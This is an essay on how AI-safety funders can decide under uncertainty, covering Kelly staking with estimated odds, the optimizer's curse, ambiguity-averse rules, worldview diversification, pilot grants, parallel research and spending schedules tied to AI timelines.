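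It is sometimes reasonable for funders to care about the difference they themselves make. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and a funder who agrees has a reason to avoid the grant that makes things worse by 8 in the good case. That reason does not apply to a safety project whose worst likely result is that it achieves nothing. Donors who want to see their own money do some good are free to spend some of it that way, but a foundation that exists to reduce extinction risk has little reason to let that wish decide its grants.

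## How should a bet change when the probabilities are guesses?

The long shot that pays twentyfold has no edge if its chance of winning is 5% rather than 10%, because the average payout then just equals the stake. A gambler who still believes the chance is 10% will stake 5.3% of the bankroll each round and lose about 1.7% a round in the long run. After 100 rounds with the expected five wins, $1,000 will have shrunk to about $190.

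Underestimating the chance of winning reduces growth less than overestimating it. If the true chance is 15%, the best stake is 10.5% of the bankroll, which could then grow by 7.0% a round. A gambler who believes the chance is 10% and stakes 5.3% still gets 5.8%. Underestimating by five percentage points therefore reduces growth by 1.2 points, while overestimating by five reduces it by 1.7 and makes the gambler lose money.

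### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Funders have reason to expect their estimates for the options they choose to be too optimistic. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if none of the estimates is biased. This is because picking the highest estimate favors options whose value has been overestimated. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With 30 options, it will average about 2.

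Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures the next year, but they still found that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

Suppose a foundation reads 30 long-shot proposals, each of which would return 20 times the grant if it succeeded. Each has a true 5% chance of success, and the staff's estimates have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the 30 estimates will be 10%. The foundation will then expect that proposal to return twice the grant, although its true expected return only equals the grant.

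Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would expect of such a project before studying it. If both follow a bell curve, the corrected value is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance. Suppose projects of some kind do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Staff estimate that a new one will do 5 units, with a standard error of 2. Then w is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the corrected value is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8.

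The correction can change which project looks best. A second project with an estimate of 3 and a standard error of only 0.5 has a corrected value of 2.6, so it overtakes the first. If all the estimates were equally reliable, the expectations would fall but the order would stay the same. A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* therefore worries about comparisons between causes, since the value of AI safety research is much less certain than the short-term benefit of giving poor people cash.

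The result depends heavily on the prior, and one reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post, objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. If the standard deviation of project quality is 3 instead of 1, the speculative project is ahead again, 3.8 to 2.9 after correction. Under the narrower prior, only about 1 project in 30,000 would do 5 units of good. A funder looking for rare, outstanding projects should not start by assuming that they hardly exist. If quality follows a power law, outstanding projects are more common than a bell curve implies, and high estimates need less correction.

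With enough data, a funder could learn the prior from past projects. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that, in tests at Meta, a correction of this type reduced bias better than existing methods, even when its modeling assumptions were substantially wrong. But AI safety funders rarely have measured results like Meta's to compare with the original estimates, so their priors remain largely a matter of judgment.

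### Kelly stakes with estimated odds

The Kelly formula has the same weakness, because gamblers put an estimated probability into it as if it were the true one. Baker and McHale's *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2013) showed that gamblers should shrink the resulting stake. Shrunken stakes did better than full Kelly stakes in simulations and on tennis betting data.

Suppose the long shot's true chance is 10%, but a forecaster is equally likely to say 5% or 15%. A Kelly bettor stakes nothing after hearing 5%, but 10.5% of the bankroll after hearing 15%. That is twice the right amount, and the bankroll grows by only 1.0% a round. Average growth over both forecasts is 0.5%. A bettor who halves every stake would bet nothing or 5.3%, which doubles average growth to 1.0%.

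A rough general rule follows from the fact that, near the best stake, the growth lost rises with the square of the error. The bettor should multiply the Kelly stake by

f*² / (f*² + s²)

where f* is the Kelly stake at the true odds and s is the standard error of the estimated stake. On the 60% even-money coin, f* is 20%, and an error of 5 percentage points in the probability changes the stake by 10 points. The multiplier is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01), or 0.8. If the error in the probability is 10 points, the multiplier is one half. Since a real bettor doesn't know f*, the multiplier is itself an estimate. The cut also depends on what the bettor wants to avoid: Chu, Wu and Swartz found that different ways of scoring errors led to markedly different stakes.

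Not everyone agrees that uncertainty about the odds should lower the stake. *Never Go Full Kelly*, another LessWrong post, used Baker and McHale's result to argue for betting less. A commenter asked why this should matter to a bettor with logarithmic utility, who needs only a single probability. The mathematics supports this objection. If the gambler thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, staking 5.3% gives an expected growth rate of 2.1%, the average of −1.7% and 5.8%, which is the same as if the gambler knew the chance was 10%.

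The two sides describe different situations. In Baker and McHale's analysis, the truth is fixed and the bettor uses a raw estimate that scatters around it. The commenter's 10% is what the bettor believes after accounting for everything, including the tendency of attractive estimates to be too high. So a funder with logarithmic utility should correct an estimate once and bet the full Kelly stake on the corrected estimate. Cutting the stake again for the same uncertainty would count it twice. A funder with η above 1 has a further reason for caution if it will bet repeatedly on the same estimate, because an error in that estimate would hurt it in every round.

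A simple way to correct a gambler's estimate is to average it with the bookmaker's. A payout of twenty times the stake implies a 5% chance. Averaging that with the gambler's 10% gives 7.5%, for which the Kelly stake is 2.6%, half the stake for the gambler's own estimate. Morse shows, in research notes on the Kelly rule, that a bettor who gives weight k to their own probability and the rest to the bookmaker's will stake exactly k times the Kelly amount for their own probability. Rising and Wyner (2012) found a similar connection between fractional Kelly investing and the statistical correction of estimates. Grants have no bookmaker, but a funder can give some weight to the opinions of other funders who turned the project down.

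### When time runs unevenly

A bettor can have the right probability of winning and still be wrong about how returns behave. Markets have quiet and hectic periods, and prices can move as much in one hectic day as in an ordinary week. *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk* (Cherubini, 2025) represents this with a clock that speeds up and slows down at random.

On an even-money bet with a 53% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is 6% and growth falls to zero at a stake of about 12%. With a clock whose variance is 0.5, growth falls to zero at about 8%. The Kelly stake still makes money, but it is too large. The growth rate becomes

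[p(1 + f)^(−0.5) + q(1 − f)^(−0.5) − 1] / (−0.5)

which is highest at a stake of 4%. Apart from a constant, this is the expected utility of someone with η = 1.5 who makes the same bet without the random clock. An investor who only wants growth should therefore bet as if more risk-averse than a Kelly bettor.

This happens because the stated gains and losses are now only averages over fast and slow periods. The ordinary formula leaves out the variation around those averages, and that variation slows growth. This doesn't contradict Breiman's theorems, which assume that the gambler knows the exact payouts.

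The effect could be large for an endowment. Cherubini cites estimates of the clock's variance in American stock indexes that range from 0.38 to 0.73. In a stock-market example with an ordinary Kelly share of 64%, these variances lower the best share to between 37% and 46%. But another common model of the clock, with the same variance, gives growth rates much closer to those of the ordinary Kelly formula. Even an investor with an infinite horizon would need to know how the clock behaves to know which growth rate to expect.

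### Acting on several probabilities at once

Each correction so far has produced a single better estimate. Some decision theorists think the evidence can be too weak to justify any single estimate, and that people may reasonably treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

Many people prefer bets whose odds they know, a preference called ambiguity aversion. The classic example comes from Daniel Ellsberg. A bag holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". They choose the bet with known odds both times, but no single probability of drawing black fits both choices, because the first implies black is less likely than red and the second implies it is more likely.

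Suppose the foundation with $100 million and three rival approaches has three advisers with different threat models, who disagree about which approach will work.

| Adviser | Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Chance that C works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Omar | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Petra | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The advisers' probabilities average to the original 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose also that returns are constant, so that each $1 million spent on the right approach does one unit of good. A foundation that trusts the advisers equally and maximizes expected value will give everything to A and expect 50 units of good, while Petra would expect only 20 from the same decision.

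Gilboa and Schmeidler set out a worst-case rule in 1989 that judges each option by its lowest expected utility across all plausible sets of probabilities. One of the principles they derived it from, which they call uncertainty aversion, is that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Under this rule the foundation should split its money equally. Exactly one approach will work, so an equal split does 33 units of good whichever adviser is right. Any other split would do less good in expectation under at least one adviser's probabilities.

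*A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposes a less extreme rule. The funder works out an option's expected utility under each set of probabilities, applies a function φ to each result, and averages the results, weighted by how much it trusts each set. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out at higher values, low estimates count for more. With φ(x) = −1/x, the foundation should give 80% to A, 20% to C and nothing to B. C gets money even though it is the least likely to work on average, because Petra favors it and her estimates are the ones under which A does worst. Funding C therefore insures the foundation against her being right, which funding B would not do. The paper also shows that the worst-case rule is the limit of this model as ambiguity aversion becomes infinite.

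| Rule | Money for A, B and C | Units Nora expects | Units Omar expects | Units Petra expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100/0/0 | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion, φ(x) = −1/x | 80/0/20 | 65 | 41 | 26 |
| Worst case | 33/33/33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

In robust satisficing, the funder first decides what result would be good enough. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) recommends choosing the option that achieves that result under the widest range of circumstances. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines a version that counts how many plausible sets of probabilities give each option a satisfactory expected value.

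If the foundation considers 30 units good enough, an equal split satisfies all three advisers. If it requires 40, the equal split satisfies none of them, and no other split satisfies all three. Putting everything on A satisfies only Nora and Omar at either threshold. Raising the threshold from 30 to 40 therefore makes the equal split, which the worst-case rule selects, one of the worst options. The method gives a funder no way to choose the threshold.

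Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy with elections to explain why a funder might count satisfactory results instead of best ones. Suppose each adviser votes only for the option they think is best, and A gets two votes while C gets one. If the foundation then lists two slightly different versions of A, its supporters, Nora and Omar, may each choose a different one, and A loses its lead although nothing about the research has changed. Letting advisers approve every option that is good enough avoids this, provided that the threshold stays fixed regardless of what else is on the list.

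Mogensen and Thorstad also raise a difficulty for their own version. Counting the advisers equally looks like giving each a one-third chance of being right. But then the foundation could simply average the advisers' estimates, get 50%, 30% and 20%, and maximize expected value. One possible answer, they suggest, is that the count measures how broadly the evidence supports an option, and that there may be no single correct set of probabilities for an adviser to be right about. They aren't sure this will persuade everyone.

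### Would the worst-case rule forbid speculative research?

Mogensen and Thorstad object to the worst-case rule mainly because it gives extreme opinions too much weight. If 98 more advisers joined the foundation and all agreed with Nora, the rule would still require an equal split, because Omar's and Petra's estimates would remain on the list.

A worst-case rule can rule out speculative research altogether. A worst-case Kelly bettor who puts the long shot's chance between 5% and 15% would stake nothing, because the edge is zero at 5%. Or suppose a research project would do 100 units of good if it succeeded, and advisers put its chance of success anywhere from 0% to 20%. Its worst-case value is zero, so a funder following the rule would prefer any grant that is certain to do even a tenth of a unit. Almost every approach to AI safety has some competent critic who thinks it is worthless, so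 the funder would reject those approaches whenever a safe alternative existed. The foundation avoided this result only because one of the three approaches in its example had to work.

The rule can also favor research when the uncertainty is about the danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is somewhere between 1% and 50%, and everyone agrees a research program would cut it by a tenth. The worst case is a 50% chance, where the program does the most good because it cuts the risk by five percentage points. But if the program might have no effect, the worst case is a 50% chance of catastrophe and useless research, so the rule again favors the safe alternative. Funders of speculative research are usually uncertain about both the danger and the program's effect.

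Excluding very unlikely opinions would prevent some of these results, but the funder would need the probabilities it was trying to do without to set the cutoff. Robust satisficing is less vulnerable to a single pessimist because the funder could still approve the project if most advisers thought it good enough.

### Dividing money among worldviews

Large funders can respond to rival worldviews more practically, by giving some money to each. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explained this policy in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favors one kind of giving. It can include beliefs about facts, morality and how to handle uncertainty.

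Karnofsky first gave the case against the policy. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages could spare over 200 hens per dollar, which Karnofsky treated as roughly equal to one year of hen life per cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and no good if chickens don't matter morally. The two causes would be about equally good only by coincidence, so a funder that doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing seems to have reason to spend everything on the cause it guesses is better.

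His reply rested partly on diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as AI risk, giving ten times as much would do only about twice as much good, which corresponds to η = 0.7. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and the best is five times as good as each of the others. Putting the whole budget into the best does 10 units of good, where one unit is the good that a tenth of the budget does in one of the others. An equal split does 5 + 9 = 14 units. The formula for diminishing returns puts 53% into the best worldview and about 5% into each of the others, which does 15.7 units.

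Karnofsky also imagined people with different values who did not yet know which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on the others' priorities. The rich person would give up perhaps half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, but everyone else would gain far more. He also argued that working in several causes would let the funder change direction quickly if its opinions changed, and would give it a better chance of seeing at least one success. He did not think the policy suited someone who gives $100,000 a year or less, or someone who is confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

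Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, which replaced the 2016 version in November 2025, names four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an outlook that includes animals. The 2016 version began with expected value, but the new one gives most weight to the idea that there may be no common scale for comparing worldviews. Coefficient Giving says it generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview. It says it has no precise formula and accepts that this approach will not maximize impact by any single standard.

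One objection is that the policy is either unnecessary or poorly justified. If the worldviews can be compared, a funder can already use expected value with diminishing returns to work out how far to spread its money. If they can't, it is unclear why a worldview's credibility should determine its share of the money. Coefficient Giving itself says the claim that they can't be compared is controversial.

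Fixed shares can also waste opportunities. If a funder has excellent catastrophic-risk projects this year and expects better global-health projects next year, a loan from the global-health budget to the catastrophic-risk budget would let both fund better projects. If the funder allowed such loans and other trades between worldviews, the budgets might end up very different from the original ones, and most of the money could go to projects that rank highly under one worldview.

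Coefficient Giving uses the policy to divide money between causes, so it affects AI safety's total funding more than the choice of projects within it. But the same idea could work for rival threat models. Suppose the foundation gives Nora, Omar and Petra each a third of its $100 million. If returns are constant, Nora and Omar will put everything on A and Petra will put everything on C, so the split between A, B and C will be 67/0/33. If returns are logarithmic and each adviser divides their share by their own probabilities, the split will be 50/30/20, the same as if the foundation had averaged the probabilities and maximized expected value.

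With constant returns, the result depends on how the foundation counts outlooks. Nora and Omar agree that A is the best approach, so the foundation could treat them as one outlook and Petra as another. C's share would then rise from a third to a half, even though nobody has learned anything new about C.

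## When should a funder start small, and when commit a large sum at once?

A foundation whose advisers disagree about an approach can make a small first grant to find out more, then expand the work if it goes well or stop if it goes badly. Economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from deciding after seeing the result.

### A pilot before a program

Suppose a research program costs $20 million and has a 10% chance of resting on a sound idea. If the idea is sound, the program does as much good as $150 million of the foundation's usual grants. Its expected value is 0.1 × 150, or $15 million, so the foundation should turn it down. The program would break even if the idea had a 13.3% chance of being sound (20/150).

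A small team could test the idea for a year for $1 million. Suppose a sound idea passes this test 80% of the time and an unsound one passes 20% of the time. The chance of a pass is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. After a pass, the chance that the idea is sound rises to 0.08/0.26, or 31%, and after a fail it drops to 2.7%. The foundation should therefore pay for the program only after a pass. The net value of this plan, in millions of dollars, is

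0.08 × 150 − 0.26 × 20 − 1 = 5.8

The pilot makes a program that was not worth funding worth considering, though the foundation will drop one sound idea in five.

A pilot is worth running only if its result could change the decision. If the idea had a 50% chance of being sound, a failed test would still leave a 20% chance, enough to justify the program, so the foundation should skip the test. A test can also be too weak to change the decision. If the team is so small that a sound idea would pass only 25% of the time, a pass raises the chance from 10% to just 12%, which is still below the break-even point.

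Pilots are especially useful when a funder can run several. Suppose the foundation has $100 million and ten independent ideas like this one, and needs only one to work. Fully funding five at random gives a 41% chance of success. Piloting all ten and expanding up to four that pass gives a 56% chance and costs about $60 million on average.

### Trying the long shot first

The foundation may also have to choose which project to try first. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem in which a searcher pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps only the best prize. Rival technologies for the same job fit this description, because a company that develops two will use only the better one.

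The solution gives each project an index, which is the value of a result already in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between trying the project and stopping. Suppose a project costs c and has a chance p of producing a result worth R, and otherwise produces nothing. If the searcher already has a result worth z, trying the project gains p × (R − z) on average and costs c. The two are equal when

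z = R − c/p

The searcher should try projects in order from highest index to lowest, and stop once the best result so far is worth more than every remaining index.

| | Long shot | Safe project |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 1 |
| Result if it succeeds | 20 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 90% |
| Expected value after cost | 1 | 4.4 |
| Index | 10 | 4.9 |

The long shot should go first, although its expected value is much lower. If it succeeds, as it does in one case out of ten, the funder can stop and save the safe project's cost of 1. A funder who starts with the safe project will try the long shot anyway, because even a success on the safe project is worth only 6, which is below the long shot's index of 10. Starting with the long shot therefore raises the value of the whole plan from 4.86 to 4.96. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, gives the same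 kind of explanation.

The gain is also small in Weitzman's own example. One technology, alpha, costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The other, omega, costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. Developed alone, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. If the organization can develop both, starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with alpha 55.9. The rule is a reason to try long shots early, but a funder that can afford only one project should choose the one with the highest expected value.

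If every success would be worth the same, a funder should start with the project that offers the highest chance of success per dollar. A $1 million project with a 5% chance should come before a $20 million project with a 50% chance, because it offers 5 percentage points per million dollars instead of 2.5.

Weitzman listed many conditions for the rule, including that the projects are independent, the searcher tries them one at a time, and no project pays off before the search ends. A deadline favors safer projects, since the searcher may not get to a second one. If projects are related, it may be better to start with one that reveals something about the others, but Weitzman found no simple rule for this. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) later extended the index to some searchers who are still learning how good their options are. *Whether or not to open Pandora's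 box* (Doval, 2017) showed that the order and the stopping point can change if the searcher may choose a project without trying it first, much as a funder may skip the pilot.

The rule also assumes that a second success adds nothing. This suits rival methods for one task, but not protections that work better together.

### Running approaches in parallel

Trying projects one at a time saves money but takes longer. Suppose five independent methods each cost $1 million, take two years and have a 20% chance of working, and one success is enough. Together they have a 67% chance of at least one success. A funder who tries them in turn and stops at the first success spends $3.4 million on average. A success, if one comes, takes about five years on average and can take ten. Running all five at once costs $5 million and gives the answer in two years. A funder with only four years left would have time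 to try only two in turn, for a 36% chance of success. Scherer (1966) analyzed this tradeoff in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, for research with many approaches that are each unlikely to work.

The economist Richard Nelson studied parallel research for the US Air Force. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959), an earlier version of his well-known 1961 article, recommends trying several approaches at once when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. This works particularly well if the early stages remove much of the uncertainty, because the funder can then drop the weaker approaches before they become expensive.

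How many approaches to run depends on how likely each is to work and how much a success is worth. If each independent approach has a probability p of working, the nth matters only if the others all fail, so it adds p × (1 − p)^(n−1) to the chance of at least one success. If a success is worth 100 times the cost of one attempt, it is worth running 6 approaches that each have a 50% chance, 14 that have a 20% chance or 22 that have a 10% chance. If the chance is below 1%, even the first attempt costs more than its expected value. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, likewise found that funders should back more approaches when the benefits are larger and each approach is less likely to succeed. Scherer also found that running several approaches at once, then trying more if they fail, was more profitable still.

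*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) re-examines the Manhattan Project, a famous case of parallel research. The project enriched uranium by three methods while also making plutonium in reactors. In 1945 its engineers combined the three enrichment methods, which had begun as competing options, by passing uranium through each kind of plant in turn.

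### Does the threat of stopping discourage bold research?

The pilot calculation assumes researchers will do the same work however the funder judges it. But researchers who know they will lose their funding after a bad first year may choose a topic that is sure to produce something.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appointed investigators for five years, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. Investigators it dropped kept some funding for another two years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, usually funded specific projects for three to five years and was less forgiving of failure.

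The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and a comparison group of 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes. After adjusting for differences in their earlier records, the researchers estimated that HHMI's support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they took greater risks, and not just that HHMI had picked better scientists.

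The evidence is not conclusive, because HHMI chose its investigators and no adjustment can capture everything its reviewers saw in them. HHMI also provided generous funding, so the money may explain some of the effect. All these scientists already had strong records, which many applicants in a young field lack.

A funder can reduce the conflict between staged grants and bold research by judging a pilot on whether it answered its question. A team that shows convincingly that its idea is unsound has saved the funder $20 million and could receive money for its next idea.

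### Warren Weaver's bet on molecular biology

The best-known case for concentrating funds comes from Warren Weaver, a mathematician who took over the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. Weaver wanted to apply the methods of physics and chemistry to biology, and in 1938 he named the resulting field molecular biology. According to FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, about 80% of the division's budget went to this field for about two decades, although many key experiments in the first five years barely worked or never ran. Fifteen of the 18 Nobel Prizes awarded for molecular biology by 1965 went to people the foundation had funded, on average about two decades before they won. FreakTakes concludes that funders should find people like Weaver and let them specialize.

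Weaver originally planned a less concentrated bet. His first plan, from 1932, also covered the earth and atmosphere, psychology, the structure of matter, and probability theory, according to the historian Kohler in *The Management of Science*. The foundation's president, Max Mason, cut most of this. The Depression then reduced the foundation's income, and the trustees dropped earth science in 1934. Kohler attributes the choice of field to "historical contingency". An earlier director of the division had proposed research on the science behind agriculture and forestry, and might have taken the division in that direction if he had stayed.

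Weaver also diversified within the field. By the end of 1934 he had selected 39 projects, including 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, and 6 in genetics. A typical grant paid about $6,700 a year for three years. He kept embryology small because he thought it was not yet ready for the new methods, and in 1937 he was glad to give up hormone research, which had lost its early promise. He also decided against building up biophysics, which would have needed new professorships and laboratories. Weaver concentrated on one field but staged his bets within it, so his record does not support putting 80% of a budget into one laboratory.

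The Nobel count is weak evidence that the strategy caused the success. Kohler notes that large private foundations were the main patrons of American academic science before the Second World War, so many leading biologists would probably have received Rockefeller money under any policy. The count also leaves out grantees who achieved little. Weaver himself wrote in 1936 that a considerable part of the money had increased the amount of research without significantly changing its nature or quality.

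Historians disagree about how much the foundation mattered. In 1982, Pnina Abir-Am argued that it sped up the use of molecular methods but did not directly create the discipline that emerged in the 1960s, and four other historians replied (García Deister, 2011, *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*). The more common view, repeated in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, is that Weaver and the foundation played a vital early role. But the Rockefeller Archive Center notes that the foundation had already supported physics and chemistry for more than a decade, and that government and industry were funding molecular biology on a larger scale by the 1950s.

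People study Weaver's bet because it paid off, which also introduces selection bias. If 20 foundations each spent two decades on a different field, and each had a 10% chance of a similar success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88%. Its director would look skilled even if all 20 had chosen their fields at random. FreakTakes answers that Weaver succeeded again by moving the division's money into crop research that grew into the Green Revolution. A second success makes luck a less likely explanation, but it came from the same rich and well-connected foundation. A fair test would need a list of every funder that concentrated on one field for decades, including those that nobody writes about.

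Weaver's case shows that a field can be worth funding even if early results are slow. David Edsall, a trustee the foundation consulted in 1934, doubted that large spending would bring quick results but expected the work to be important within a few decades. A funder who demanded a breakthrough within five years would probably have stopped too soon.

### Conditions that favor each course

| | Start small | Commit a large sum |
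|---|---|---|
| Speed of results | A first result arrives within months or a year | Nothing informative arrives for many years |
| What a small grant can show | Sound and unsound ideas give clearly different results | Both look much the same at small scale |
| Size of team needed | A few people can make progress | The work needs a full laboratory or a lot of computing power |
| Time left | There is time to expand the work after a pilot | A pilot would use up much of the remaining time |

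Whether to run a pilot first can depend on how much value would be lost by waiting. Suppose the idea from the pilot example has a 20% chance of being sound instead of 10%. Funding the $20 million program immediately is then worth $10 million after costs, while running the pilot first is worth $16.6 million if the delay does no harm. Starting the program immediately is better if waiting a year reduces the value of a success by more than about 27%. A funder who expects dangerous AI systems soon might well expect a reduction that large.

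A large grant with a built-in review can be better than either starting with a separate pilot or committing the full sum at once. Suppose the program costs $5 million a year for four years and its first year is as informative as the pilot. Starting immediately and stopping after a bad first year is worth $14.2 million. This beats the separate pilot if a year's delay reduces the value of success by more than about 10%. Resolution's grant has some of this flexibility because part of it depends on hiring and computing needs.

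On these figures, giving up the right to stop costs the foundation $4.2 million, the difference between $14.2 million and $10 million. A guarantee could still be worth that much if it attracted better researchers or freed them to try bolder ideas, and so raised the program's chance of success from 20% to about 23%.

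## How much should be spent now, and how should the rest be invested?

The more a foundation grants this year, the less it can invest for later grants. How fast it should spend depends on how much unspent money earns, how quickly extra grants within a year become less useful, and how soon someone might develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

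### A simple spending rule

Suppose that each year's spending has its own diminishing returns, with curvature η, and that research helps only if the foundation pays for it before transformative AI arrives. Each year there is a chance h that it arrives, and unspent money earns a return r. A dollar saved for a year becomes 1 + r dollars, but the foundation has only a 1 − h chance of being able to use them. On the best schedule, it can't gain by moving a dollar from one year to the next, so

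s₁^(−η) = (1 − h)(1 + r) × s₂^(−η)

where s₁ is this year's spending and s₂ is next year's. Spending should therefore change by a factor of [(1 − h)(1 + r)]^(1/η) every year. If the endowment changes by the same factor, the share to spend each year is

1 − [(1 − h)(1 + r)]^(1/η) / (1 + r)

At η = 1, the spending rate is h. A foundation with logarithmic returns that sees a 10% chance of transformative AI each year should spend 10% of its endowment each year, whatever its investments earn. The table assumes a 5% investment return.

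| Chance of transformative AI each year | Even odds within | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 10% | 7 years | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 3 years | 33% | 20% | 13% |

When the yearly chance is higher than the investment return, waiting loses more than it earns. A funder with a low η should then spend fastest, because it can spend a lot in one year without running out of good projects. When the chance is lower than the return, the same funder has the most reason to wait.

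The rule assumes that money is worthless once transformative AI arrives. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a forum post that models all AI safety donors as a single group, instead gives leftover money a logarithmic value, which is a reason to keep some. The rule also leaves out other donors and the possibility that research achieves nothing until enough of it has been done.

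### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, October 2022) presents a more detailed model. It imagines one funder who controls all the money committed to AI risk, which it puts at $4 billion. The funder wants the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence) to go well, and can spend on research or on influence over the companies and governments that shape AI.

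In the model, spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with diminishing returns within each year. The stocks can lose value, for example when old research doesn't apply to new kinds of AI. Influence also gets more expensive as others compete for it. Together, the two stocks determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives by the chance of success if it does, then adds up the results. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest total.

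Cook and Corlouer assumed that unspent money would grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5% within ten years. They also discounted the future by 2% a year, to allow for other catastrophes and for research that would happen anyway. These assumptions gave the following average annual spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of capital. Their figures for the hard cases vary slightly, so the table gives ranges.

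| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Funders were then spending at most 3% a year. The hard case has both the highest and the lowest spending rates because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is close, the funder has to spend heavily right away to reach the steep part of the curve. With more time, the funder can let its money grow and reach that part later.

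Choosing a moderately wrong spending schedule made little difference in the model. In most cases, the best schedule did only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's investment growth and keeping the capital constant. Starting with ten times as much money roughly doubled the model's score, which matches Karnofsky's guess about the returns to spending on AI risk. Both results are estimates, like Karnofsky's, because Cook and Corlouer chose their inputs by judgment. They urged readers to enter their own.

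The paper gives the FTX Foundation and Open Philanthropy as examples of its intended funders. FTX filed for bankruptcy 18 days after the paper was published. The paper's model assumes that unspent money grows smoothly at a rate the user sets, so we can learn little from it about a funder whose capital might vanish.

Two months later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used an extension of the model to estimate how much a funder would gain from more accurate forecasts. A funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines would do 40% better if it learned that they were short and adjusted its spending. A funder who made the opposite correction, from short to medium timelines, would do 20% better. In the model, overestimating the time available is therefore worse than underestimating it.

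### Why Coefficient Giving sped up

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and researcher training. It committed $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone. The head of this work, whose timelines have shortened, cites rapid progress in AI capabilities, the rise of coding agents and the revenue growth of AI companies.

Coefficient Giving argues that organizations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Suppose a new laboratory takes two years to become useful, and the chance of transformative AI arriving is 20% each year. A laboratory funded now has a 64% chance (0.8²) of becoming useful before transformative AI arrives, compared with 41% (0.8⁴) for one funded in two years. Investing the money at 5% a year for those two years would add only about 10%, which doesn't make up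 for reducing that chance by more than a third.

Coefficient Giving expects new money from other donors, which is another reason to spend sooner. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide between this year and a later year, returns are logarithmic, and there is no interest and no risk of AI arriving in between. If other donors will give $100 million in each year, the foundation should split its money equally. If they will give $100 million this year and $300 million in the later year, it should spend everything now, because this year's total will still be only $200 million.

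The new donors may not come, though. If others are equally likely to give $300 million or only $100 million in the later year, the foundation should spend about $78 million now and keep $22 million. Coefficient Giving says it is unclear how much money will appear and when.

### Reasons to keep a reserve

A funder can also run out of good work to fund this year, but Coefficient Giving still expects to reject many good proposals. One of its teams plans for short timelines, while the others hedge across different arrival dates for transformative AI. It thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off.

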